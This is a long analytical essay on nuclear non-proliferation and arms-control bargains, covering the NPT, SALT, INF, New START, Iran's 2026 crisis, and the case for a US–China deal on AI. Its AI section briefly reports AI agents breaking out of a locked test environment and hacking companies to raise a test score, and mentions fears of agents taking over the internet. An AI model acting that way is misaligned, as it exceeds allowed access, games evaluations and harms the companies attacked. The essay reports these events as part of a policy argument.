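A state has reason to join the treaty if the reward for joining and the penalty for staying out together make up the difference between the advantage of having a bomb and the cost of building one. This is true whether or not its rival joins. If a bomb costs 2 on some arbitrary scale and the advantage is worth 3, the reward and penalty must total at least 1. If the advantage is worth 10, they must total at least 8. A further penalty deters states from joining and then cheating, though inspectors will miss some of those that do.

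A single set of terms generous enough for the most threatened state would give every other state more than it needed to join. Great powers can concede less by offering all states a modest treaty, adding private deals for those that hesitate, and punishing the few that demand too much. The United States made a private deal of this kind with South Korea in the 1970s, when Seoul wanted to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Washington threatened to stop fuel and equipment for a reactor already under construction, but also promised to keep its forces in the country, and the sale fell through. Something similar happened in Taiwan. Verdier also tested this model on membership records and found a statistical link between the burdens a state faced, the incentives it received and its decision to join.

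The model assumes that the nuclear powers act as one. On this subject, that was a fair simplification for the United States and the Soviet Union in 1968, but it leaves out cases where one great power offers to protect a state that another is trying to punish.

### Why most states accepted an unequal treaty

Many governments restrained themselves without a threat or a private deal, even though the treaty allows only five states to have nuclear weapons. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" when he defended India's 1998 tests. Critics like him say the treaty made a temporary lead permanent by recognising only the states that had tested by the cut-off date, and that those states then policed everyone else while ignoring their own promise to disarm. Governments have also relaxed the rules for useful partners. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group,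 at American urging, exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that refuse full-scope safeguards. India had never signed the treaty, yet it obtained much of what members had given up the bomb to get.

The political scientist Joseph Nye, who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, gave the classic defence of the treaty's inequality in *NPT: The Logic of Inequality* (1985). He argued that states can regard an unequal treaty as legitimate if they think the realistic alternative is worse for them. For most members, the alternative to the NPT was a world in which their neighbours might have nuclear weapons too, not a world without them. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans in 1963 that his country could build a bomb quickly but did not wish to, and that the decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. Sweden was safer if both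 countries gave up the option, however unfair the privileges of the five recognised nuclear states.

Erlander's remark also suggests that weak demand does not fully explain why the treaty held. Demand was weak in much of the world because a bomb is expensive and can frighten neighbours into arming, and many countries had no enemy against whom it would help. But Swedish demand was weak only as long as German demand was, and each government needed to know what the other had decided. Treaty membership and inspections provided some of that information.

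If states comply because others do, the record of compliance matters as well as the rules. Kaplow (2014) tested this with data on violations of the non-proliferation rules and found strong support for the idea that an institution's track record influences whether states comply later. Despite the critics' objections, most members still gain from the treaty, but mainly because they expect other members to keep it. A few conspicuous breaches could therefore do more harm than many years of resentment at the five nuclear-weapon states.

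### Seven countries that had a choice

The states that posed the hardest problems are a better test of these explanations than the many that were never likely to build a bomb.

| State | Position under the treaty | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Signed in 1969, ratified in 1975 | None |
| India | Never joined | Tests in 1974 and 1998 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Tests in 1998 |
| South Africa | Joined in 1991 | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |
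| Iraq | Member since 1969 | Secret programme, which inspectors took apart after the 1991 Gulf War |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | First test in 2006 |
| Ukraine | Joined in 1994 | Inherited Soviet warheads and sent them to Russia by 1996 |

West Germany's nuclear restraint owed more to American protection, and to the knowledge that neither superpower would tolerate a German bomb, than to export controls. Export controls cannot explain it because the country had the industry to make its own fissile material, and in 1975 it agreed to sell Brazil both enrichment and reprocessing technology. The historian Hal Brands, who also reviewed this research for Maddux's forum, asks how much of the credit belongs to the American guarantee and how much to the American troops who made it believable. Countries without such garrisons may have needed more than a guarantee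 to forgo nuclear weapons.

India had no such protector, and its rival China had tested a bomb in 1964. On Verdier's account, India would have wanted more in return for giving up the bomb than others were willing to offer. It had also acquired nuclear technology while exporters were still competing freely, as Gheorghe emphasises. Pakistan wanted a bomb because of India, but it sought the technology later, when suppliers were restricting sales. France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant in 1978, so Pakistan relied on centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands and on a smuggling network. The suppliers' cartel made Pakistan's programme slower and more expensive but did not stop it.

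The United States relented on Pakistan's nuclear programme at the critical moment. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help, and President Carter's defence secretary said of American objections to the programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". The scholars Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller argue that American officials kept up the pressure but now aimed to persuade Pakistan, Israel and South Africa not to test or reveal their bombs. Their argument has some support, since Pakistan did not test until India tested again in 1998. But discouraging tests is a much smaller success than keeping Pakistan from building weapons, and Brands suspects that Rabinowitz and Miller overstate how firm Washington remained.

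South Africa probably disarmed mainly because of changes at home and on its borders. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the white government that had built the bombs was about to negotiate away its power. Verdier credits American diplomacy with an important role, and that diplomacy may have sped up disarmament, but South Africa had resisted outside pressure for years while it thought it needed the weapons.

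Iraq and North Korea show that signing the treaty is weak evidence of compliance. Iraq was a member throughout its secret programme and ran much of it at sites it had not declared to inspectors. The work was exposed only after Iraq lost a war. According to Verdier, North Korea's programme sped up as Soviet protection lost credibility in the late 1980s and Russia withdrew it in 1991. North Korea had little trade with the United States to lose, so Miller would expect sanctions against it to fail.

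Ukraine is the best example of Verdier's side deals. The Soviet collapse left about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, although Moscow kept the launch codes. American mediation and money helped persuade Ukraine to give up the warheads, and in 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine could not take back the warheads once it had handed them over, but Russia could break its promise at any time. Governments now considering a similar exchange have good reason to ask for allied troops or a binding alliance instead.

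No single explanation covers all seven cases. The strongest is a protector with real leverage, which also accounts for South Korea and Taiwan. Export controls slowed weapons programs. Collusion between the superpowers produced the treaty, but each still made exceptions for a state it needed. Coe and Vaynman seem right that collusion was enough only because there were so few cases like Pakistan's.

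### What nine nuclear states can prove

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today. The treaty's defenders often cite this gap, which is impressive, especially since more than thirty states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons.

Kennedy's forecast cannot show what would have happened without the treaty. He was arguing for a nuclear test ban and had reason to stress the danger. Estimates at the time also relied heavily on which countries could build a bomb, which turned out to be a poor guide to which ones intended to. Canada, Japan and Italy could all have built one but did not. Even a perfect forecast would not show what kept countries from building bombs, because the alliances, the export controls and the treaty arrived within a few decades of one another and often affected the same countries.

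The count of nine nuclear states also leaves out states that stopped just short of building a bomb. Gheorghe calls a country a hedger if it has the plants to make fissile material and could therefore build a bomb at short notice. Treaty members may legally own such plants under safeguards. A world with nine nuclear states and many hedgers would be less stable than a reader would expect from the count alone.

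Most countries able to make nuclear weapons have not done so, although many people in the early 1960s expected these weapons to spread as earlier ones had. The spread of a powerful weapon is therefore not inevitable once the science is public. Cases like South Korea and Taiwan, where documents record a government changing course under pressure, support the view that the treaty had a real but limited effect.

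### Iran and the third failed review

Members review the treaty roughly every five years and, by custom, adopt a final document only by consensus. They failed to reach one in 2015, when the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022, when Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied. They failed again in May 2026, mainly over a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and complained that the drafters had dropped a condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

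Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided over the 11th NPT Review Conference, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and that future ones should not focus on such issues, even if they can't ignore them. His argument has some merit, because a failed conference doesn't cancel any country's obligations under the treaty. However, Viet said that delegates had trouble agreeing on more than one section, and they had already cut the text heavily. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported that the text no longer included concern about North Korea's programme or a direct call on Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START.

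The dispute over Iran is harder to dismiss than the missing document because it concerns enforcement. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before Israel and the United States first bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, as Hürriyet Daily News notes in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By the IAEA's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran has since refused inspectors access to the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and President Trump said its aim was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. By November the IAEA still could not establish where the uranium was or rule out that Iran had diverted it.

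In September the agency's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China against. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association expects the Council to do nothing, since Russia and China can veto its decisions. After the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed sanctions, with Russian and Chinese votes. Twenty years later, the two countries issued a joint statement with Iran that made full inspections conditional on an end to attacks and on guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News in *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

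Coe and Vaynman's theory requires the great powers to coerce the same few states. Today one great power is using force against Iran while two others shield it. Macdonald asked in 2017 whether China would share America's interest in enforcement as the Soviet Union once did, and on this evidence it does so only when enforcement does little harm to its own friends. American resolve could weaken as well. Bell (2023) attributes past success partly to domestic consensus, which made Washington's promises and threats believable from one president to the next.

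Supporters of the strikes can reply that an unenforced treaty is worth little and that diplomacy had left Iran within reach of a weapon. The bombing did destroy equipment Iran would need to make one, but it also ended the inspections that had tracked the uranium. The precedent is discouraging, since Iraq expanded its secret nuclear work after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Other governments can also compare Iran, a treaty member that two nuclear-armed states attacked, with North Korea, which left the treaty, tested a bomb and has faced sanctions but no invasion.

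Iran is now debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the country's supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss withdrawal. Iran's foreign ministry answered that it had received no such decision and that the country still considered itself bound by the treaty, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal. If Iran followed, its neighbours would have to reconsider their own promises not to build a bomb, which made sense for them only while Iran had made the same promise.

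## Why rivals agreed to limit their own nuclear weapons, and why the limits lapsed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty restrains states without nuclear weapons but does not cap the arsenals of states that have them. From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap parts of their arsenals, although each saw the other as its most likely opponent in a war. Such limits can leave both sides better off, since each spends less and ends up about as safe as before. Yet they are uncommon. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements of all kinds since 1713, including peace terms that winners imposed on losers.

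Arms control is usually said to be rare because governments fear cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because a government that wants to prove its honesty can admit its rival's inspectors. The paper attributes governments' frequent refusal to do so to the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspections that would reveal cheating could also expose secrets. This problem had already troubled the talks of 1946, and in 1951 the CIA warned that inspections thorough enough to catch Soviet cheating would also put American secrets at risk.

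### A model of the inspection problem

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states bargain repeatedly over disputed issues. The arming state can secretly try to build new weapons, and the monitor can respond by attacking or by building weapons too. Both responses count as costly conflict. Trying to arm takes resources and may fail, and the monitor may notice the attempt. Under a deal, the arming state stops trying to arm in return for better terms, which the monitor withdraws if it catches an attempt.

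A deal is "closed" if the monitor relies on its own spies and satellites, and "open" if the arming state also cooperates, for example by admitting inspectors. A closed deal is possible if, and only if,

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*[*W*ₙ − *V*ₚ]

The last column of this table gives the numbers for an invented example. They are not estimates of any real rivalry.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
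|---|---|---|
| *δ* | Value today of a gain that comes one period later, as a share of the same gain now | 0.9 |
| *λ* | Chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period | 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |
| *τ* | Chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not succeeded | To be worked out |
| *S* | Surplus: what the two sides together save by having a deal | 2 |
| *k* | Cost of one attempt to arm | 0.2 |
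| *W*ₙ | What the arming state gets from conflict once it has the new weapons | 8 |
| *V*ₚ | What the arming state gets if the deal collapses before it has them | 1 |

The left side of the condition is the arming state's expected loss from cheating, which equals the surplus multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered. It is discovered if the attempt succeeds, since the model assumes nobody can hide a success, or if the attempt fails and the monitor notices. The right side is the temptation to cheat, which equals the expected gain from the new weapons minus the cost of trying.

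In the example, the disputed issues are worth 1 in each period, or 10 over the whole future when *δ* is 0.9. If the two sides fight before the arming state has its new weapons, the monitor gets 7 and the arming state gets 1. Conflict therefore destroys 2, the surplus that a deal would save. When an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the temptation is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 7, or 0.43. The expected loss outweighs this temptation if the monitor would detect at least 15 per cent of failed attempts.

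If the monitor's own intelligence cannot manage that, the two sides need an open deal. The first condition still applies, with *τ* now the chance of detection under inspection, and there is a second:

1 + *δW*ₒ − *k* + *δ*[*λW*ₙ + (1 − *λ*)*V*ₚ] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

*W*ₒ is what the monitor would get from conflict after its inspectors have been inside the country. *V*ₚ here is the arming state's value once it has expelled them, the 1 is the value of the current period, and the right side is the total value of 10. The deal must give the monitor at least as much as it could get by attacking with the knowledge it has gained, and the arming state at least as much as it could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. If these two amounts add up to more than the total, no terms can satisfy both sides, so the condition limits how much inspections can reveal.

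| Chance of arming in one period | Chance of detection needed | Highest conflict value for the monitor under inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 15% | about 8.5 |
| 20% | about 49% | about 7.8 |
| 30% | about 91% | about 7.1 |

Faster arming makes a deal harder because inspections must catch a larger share of failed attempts to arm, yet can raise the monitor's conflict value by less before the deal breaks down. At an arming speed of 10 per cent, inspections can raise that value from 7 to 8.5. At 30 per cent, they can raise it only to 7.1 and must catch nine in ten failed attempts.

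The detection figures are for a closed deal and would be higher with revealing inspections. Suppose inspections raised the monitor's conflict value to 7.5 and cut the arming state's to 0.5. At 20 per cent, the required chance of detection would then rise from 49 to 55 per cent, because the arming state would be weaker without the new weapons and would gain more from getting them.

In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections gave the monitor no military advantage, however strong the temptation to cheat. A monitor that learns of cheating the moment it starts can respond just as it would have without a deal, so it loses nothing by trying one. This conclusion relies on the strong assumptions that both governments know all the values in the table, that each acts as a single person, and that honest behaviour never sets off a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman show that similar results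 hold when both states can arm, but a single surplus from the deal then has to outweigh both states' temptations to cheat.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard and spies could count them. They never limited aircraft or armies. Those limits would have needed inspections, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly switch to military use. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

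Iraq in the 1990s had even more to fear from inspectors. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. American officials took this as a sign of guilt. But he had good reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while Washington was encouraging coups against him.

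These cases show that the trade-off is real, but not how often it decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety and judged how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said, but officials are not always sincere about inspections. Washington sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, expecting Moscow to refuse and take the blame.

### From the missile freeze to SALT I

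In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. According to the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, American officials did not want them either, because they worried that inspectors would learn about American warheads and the devices that help them get past defences. But they also concluded that without inspections they could not tell whether the Soviet Union was complying. In the paper's model, inspections extensive enough to detect cheating would have revealed too much about each side's weapons.

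SALT I, signed in 1972, covered many of the same weapons but had no inspectors. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance. The agreement limited silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could photograph reliably, rather than the missiles themselves.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to the launch of American spy satellites between the two negotiations. The dates don't quite fit, because the United States had been recovering film from such satellites since 1960. Their argument works better if it is about improvements in the satellites, since later ones took sharper pictures and covered more ground.

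Another explanation is that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets. Early intercontinental missiles also launched spacecraft. The Soviet R-7 put Sputnik into orbit, and the American Atlas carried the astronaut John Glenn. A photograph of one on its pad might not show what it was for. During the 1960s both countries moved to missiles that could be kept ready to fire in underground silos, while space rockets still flew from a few large launch centres. A field of silos has no civilian use, so a photograph of one was good evidence of a missile force.

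Either change would raise *τ*, the chance of detection, and SALT I's limits on silos fit both explanations. If better cameras made the difference, limits should have become easier to check as cameras improved. If silos did, new weapon designs could make limits harder to check again. The mobile missiles of the late 1970s support the second explanation, because satellites had improved by then but still could not keep track of them.

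Relying on satellites also meant that SALT I left out what satellites couldn't see. It did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, and both sides went on fitting missiles with several.

### Two attempts at the INF Treaty

The Soviet SS-20 was a medium-range missile that could reach targets across Europe. The American Pershing II could reach Moscow with very little warning. Both used mobile launchers, which could move at night to avoid satellites, so a ban on such missiles needed inspectors.

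In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, Washington proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow thought the Americans would use them to study weapons the treaty did not cover. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar. Critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections.

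The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a narrower system. The factory that made the SS-20 also made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty would allow and that had an identical first stage but a different second stage. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the missile's canister. It would show whether a banned missile was leaving the factory but reveal almost nothing else. The treaty allowed this kind of permanent monitoring at one factory in each country, along with short-notice inspections of other sites. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought the system would catch enough.

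The Soviet shift on inspections was more political than technical. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspections of Soviet forces in Europe would expose how weak and disorganised they were. The political leaders overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspections had mostly been an attempt to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". At one point Moscow offered more access than the Americans were willing to give in return.

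Coe and Vaynman treat this as a reassessment in which Soviet leaders came to see the trade-off as mild. But many of the secrets were ones Moscow had refused to expose in 1983. The main difference was that Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985. A model that treats each state as a single person cannot explain why a new leader would judge the risk so differently.

### New leaders and uncertain rivals

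In her later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval within a state, such as a new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest, can make arms control more likely because other governments become less sure what that state will do. Governments that already trusted each other to show restraint may hedge by writing their understanding down and adding light reporting. Governments that expected cheating may take a risk on a deal, but only with intrusive monitoring.

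A change of leadership can make an agreement possible even if the rival government isn't convinced that the new leader is friendlier. Suppose a government was 90 per cent sure that the other side would want to cheat, but thinks the chances are about even after the other side changes leaders. An agreement that used to look pointless may now be worth trying.

The INF Treaty fits this account well. In September 1987, three months before the signing, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had also been trying to make sense of American politics, including Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the 1986 midterm elections.

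The theory is less able to explain why most upheavals don't lead to agreements. Leaders change every few years, while agreements are rare, so uncertainty can at best create an opening for one. Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 made American policy harder to predict, but no new treaty has followed. Vaynman claims only an average effect, so a single failure doesn't refute her. But it suggests that an opening may not help much if the two sides disagree about which countries should take part in the talks.

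### Parity, fear, cost and advantage

Moscow also had a simpler reason to reject the freeze. In 1964 the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles, and a freeze would have locked in that lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States. SALT I allowed it about 1,600 intercontinental missile launchers to the Americans' 1,054, while the Americans stayed ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. Coe and Vaynman mention the Soviet disadvantage of 1964 only in a footnote. It deserves more attention, because rough parity arrived during the same years as better satellites, and we cannot tell from comparing these two negotiations which mattered more.

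The parity explanation also fits the failure of arms control talks in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear bombs. But the two sides didn't always need equal forces to make a deal. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 probably mattered less for these limits than its reputation suggests. Fear may have made both governments want agreements more, but it did not solve the problem of checking compliance. Within a year, they set up a direct communications link and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. The ban left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to inspect them. The missile freeze then failed less than two years after the crisis.

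Cost has a similar weakness as an explanation. Coe and Vaynman cite an estimate that the United States spent at least $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, in 1996 prices. Independent scholars put Soviet military spending at 15 to 17 per cent of national output in the late 1980s. Such high costs give both sides more to gain from a deal, but both were already spending heavily in 1964. The growing strain on the Soviet economy may have mattered more by the time of the INF talks.

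Governments also looked for advantage, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* emphasises. Washington tended to favour limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. That explains why a hawk might sign a treaty, but the search for advantage still matters because it affects which weapons each side is willing to discuss.

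Monitoring best explains the form of the agreements, including why SALT I counted silos and the INF Treaty put a scanner at a factory gate. Parity and changes of leadership better explain their timing.

### Why New START expired

Several limits that both sides had once accepted later ended. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Inspections under that treaty had ended in 2001. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build missiles that the United States could not.

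New START lasted longer. Its inspectors made more than 300 visits before the COVID-19 pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020. The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, and in 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin extended it to 5 February 2026.

In February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He complained that the West was asking to inspect Russia's strategic bomber bases while helping Ukraine attack them. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but inspections did not resume, and both sides stopped sharing data. Putin's complaint is close to Coe and Vaynman's second condition, because information about a base is more useful to a rival that is helping someone attack it. But Russia also wanted to pressure Washington over its support for Ukraine, so the fear of spying may have been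 partly a pretext.

In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that Moscow says it never got an answer. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) blames Trump for turning the offer down and for letting the treaty expire without trying to negotiate a replacement.

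Putin's offer did not restore inspections, which was a real weakness. Satellite images show silos but not how many warheads each missile carries, and both countries have spare warheads in storage. Some Americans also wanted to be free to load more warheads as China's arsenal grew. Even so, another year of restraint would have given both sides time to negotiate, and either could have abandoned the limits if it saw the other breaking them.

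Washington's main demand was that China join. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called for a "new era" of arms control that would include Beijing. Trump has said that China could match the American arsenal within five years, Kommersant's *Трамп* reports. China refused to join talks in August 2025, saying that the American and Russian arsenals were far larger than its own. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Beijing has long said that the other two should cut their arsenals substantially before asking it to accept limits.

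Both positions make sense. American planners expect to have to deter two large nuclear powers at once, and a treaty with Russia alone would restrict the United States while China kept building. For China, a freeze at current numbers would make its inferiority permanent, much as the 1964 proposal would have made the Soviet Union's permanent. An equal ceiling at New START's level would hardly restrict China. Inspections are probably also riskier for China, because a smaller force depends more on an enemy not knowing where its weapons are.

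Russia, for its part, said in October 2026 through its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, that future talks with Washington could not ignore the British and French arsenals. Earlier that year, France had announced that it would increase its arsenal and stop publishing its size. A new bargain may need the agreement of five governments rather than two.

### Talks since the expiry

Trump proposed a new agreement when Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026. In October he said the United States was already negotiating reductions with Russia and China, but there is little sign of this. Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November, though officials had low hopes of a major deal, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue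 on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Xi also proposed a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis.

In *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026), William Yang of the International Crisis Group said that China had avoided committing to a three-way negotiation it considers unfair. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet for early three-way talks on nuclear disarmament (RT, *Рябков*, 2026). In December the Arms Control Association reported that no negotiations had begun in any format.

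The association wants the five recognised nuclear states to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to their existing missiles and bombers while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. Satellites could check much of the freeze on missiles and bombers, but the warhead promise would be hard to verify without inspectors. China would also have to accept a smaller arsenal than the United States and Russia have.

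## The case that leading states can strike a similar bargain on AI

In 2026, the year New START expired, some of the people who build AI asked governments to prepare limits on its development. They and several writers on AI policy hope the United States and China could strike bargains on AI like those Washington and Moscow once struck on nuclear weapons. The argument has four premises: few states can build frontier models, chips are a bottleneck, the two rivals fear some of the same things, and the leading states have something to offer other states.

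### Why a bargain looks possible

Very few governments would have to agree at the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next developer elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. If these estimates are right, neither country can safely slow down without the other, but together they would have some time to bring in other countries.

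Leading states might also be able to keep others from catching up, because so few suppliers make advanced chips. The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024). At the time, the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML could build the machines that print their finest patterns. O'Keefe compares controlling chips to controlling highly enriched uranium. Chips look easier to control in one respect, since uranium turned out to be common and Pakistan could build centrifuges from stolen designs.

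Leading states can agree on distribution controls if they share an interest in keeping others out, but to accept limits they also need a reason to restrain themselves. AI may give them one that nuclear weapons did not. An American missile in its silo mainly threatened the Soviet Union, while an AI system that escaped control would also threaten the country that built it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Terrorists who used AI to make a pathogen would also threaten both countries and benefit neither government.

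How much a shared fear helps depends on how strong it is. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-country AI race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the countries, the advantage from winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. In some cases both countries pause, and in others both race. Each may also prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the country behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, that sprint ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, and a shortage of chips does not end it. The case for a bargain therefore depends on Beijing and Washington believing in the danger, whatever its true size.

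The leading states also have something to trade with the rest of the world. Atoms for Peace offered reactors, and India made the plutonium for its first bomb in one. AI companies can instead sell access to a model that stays in their own data centres, so the customer never holds the weights. A customer can still train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers, a practice called distillation, but selling access gives away much less than supplying a reactor did.

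### What developers asked for in 2026

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July. By the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools for automated AI development, in which AI systems build the next ones. A government could agree to this without limiting AI development because, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories were asking to prepare for coordination, not to slow down now.

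Amodei soon asked for more. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to make their systems safer. His plan has three steps:

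- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to exempt them from competition law for some of this.
- The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with China. The New Indian Express describes four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One of them is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, for which Amodei takes SALT as his model.

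The speed limit is the most ambitious borrowing from nuclear arms control, and the newspaper objects that SALT capped missiles, which satellites could count.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits and compulsory risk assessments. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and he wanted Washington to work with Beijing on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

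Amodei is therefore asking China to slow down while it is behind, and to keep doing without the best chips. In 1964 the Soviet Union rejected a missile freeze that would have preserved an American lead. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, likewise recommends lengthening the American lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. This leverage works only if Washington is willing to give some of it up, because otherwise China has little reason to slow down.

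Some critics distrust Amodei's call to slow the race because a slower race might suit the company in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning that race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. But the employees who signed the July letter work for several competing companies, and Amodei asks for laws as well as promises. The promises have already proved hard to keep. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security thus appears even when companies invite the inspectors.

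### Keeping dangerous models from third parties

The least demanding design copies the collusion behind the NPT. The United States and China would go on competing, but each would keep others from obtaining its most dangerous models. They would first have to agree on tests of danger, such as measuring how much a model helps an amateur make a pathogen. If a model proved dangerous, its developer could still sell access to it with safeguards, but could not publish the weights or give them to anyone, including allies. Both governments would also require companies to protect weights from theft.

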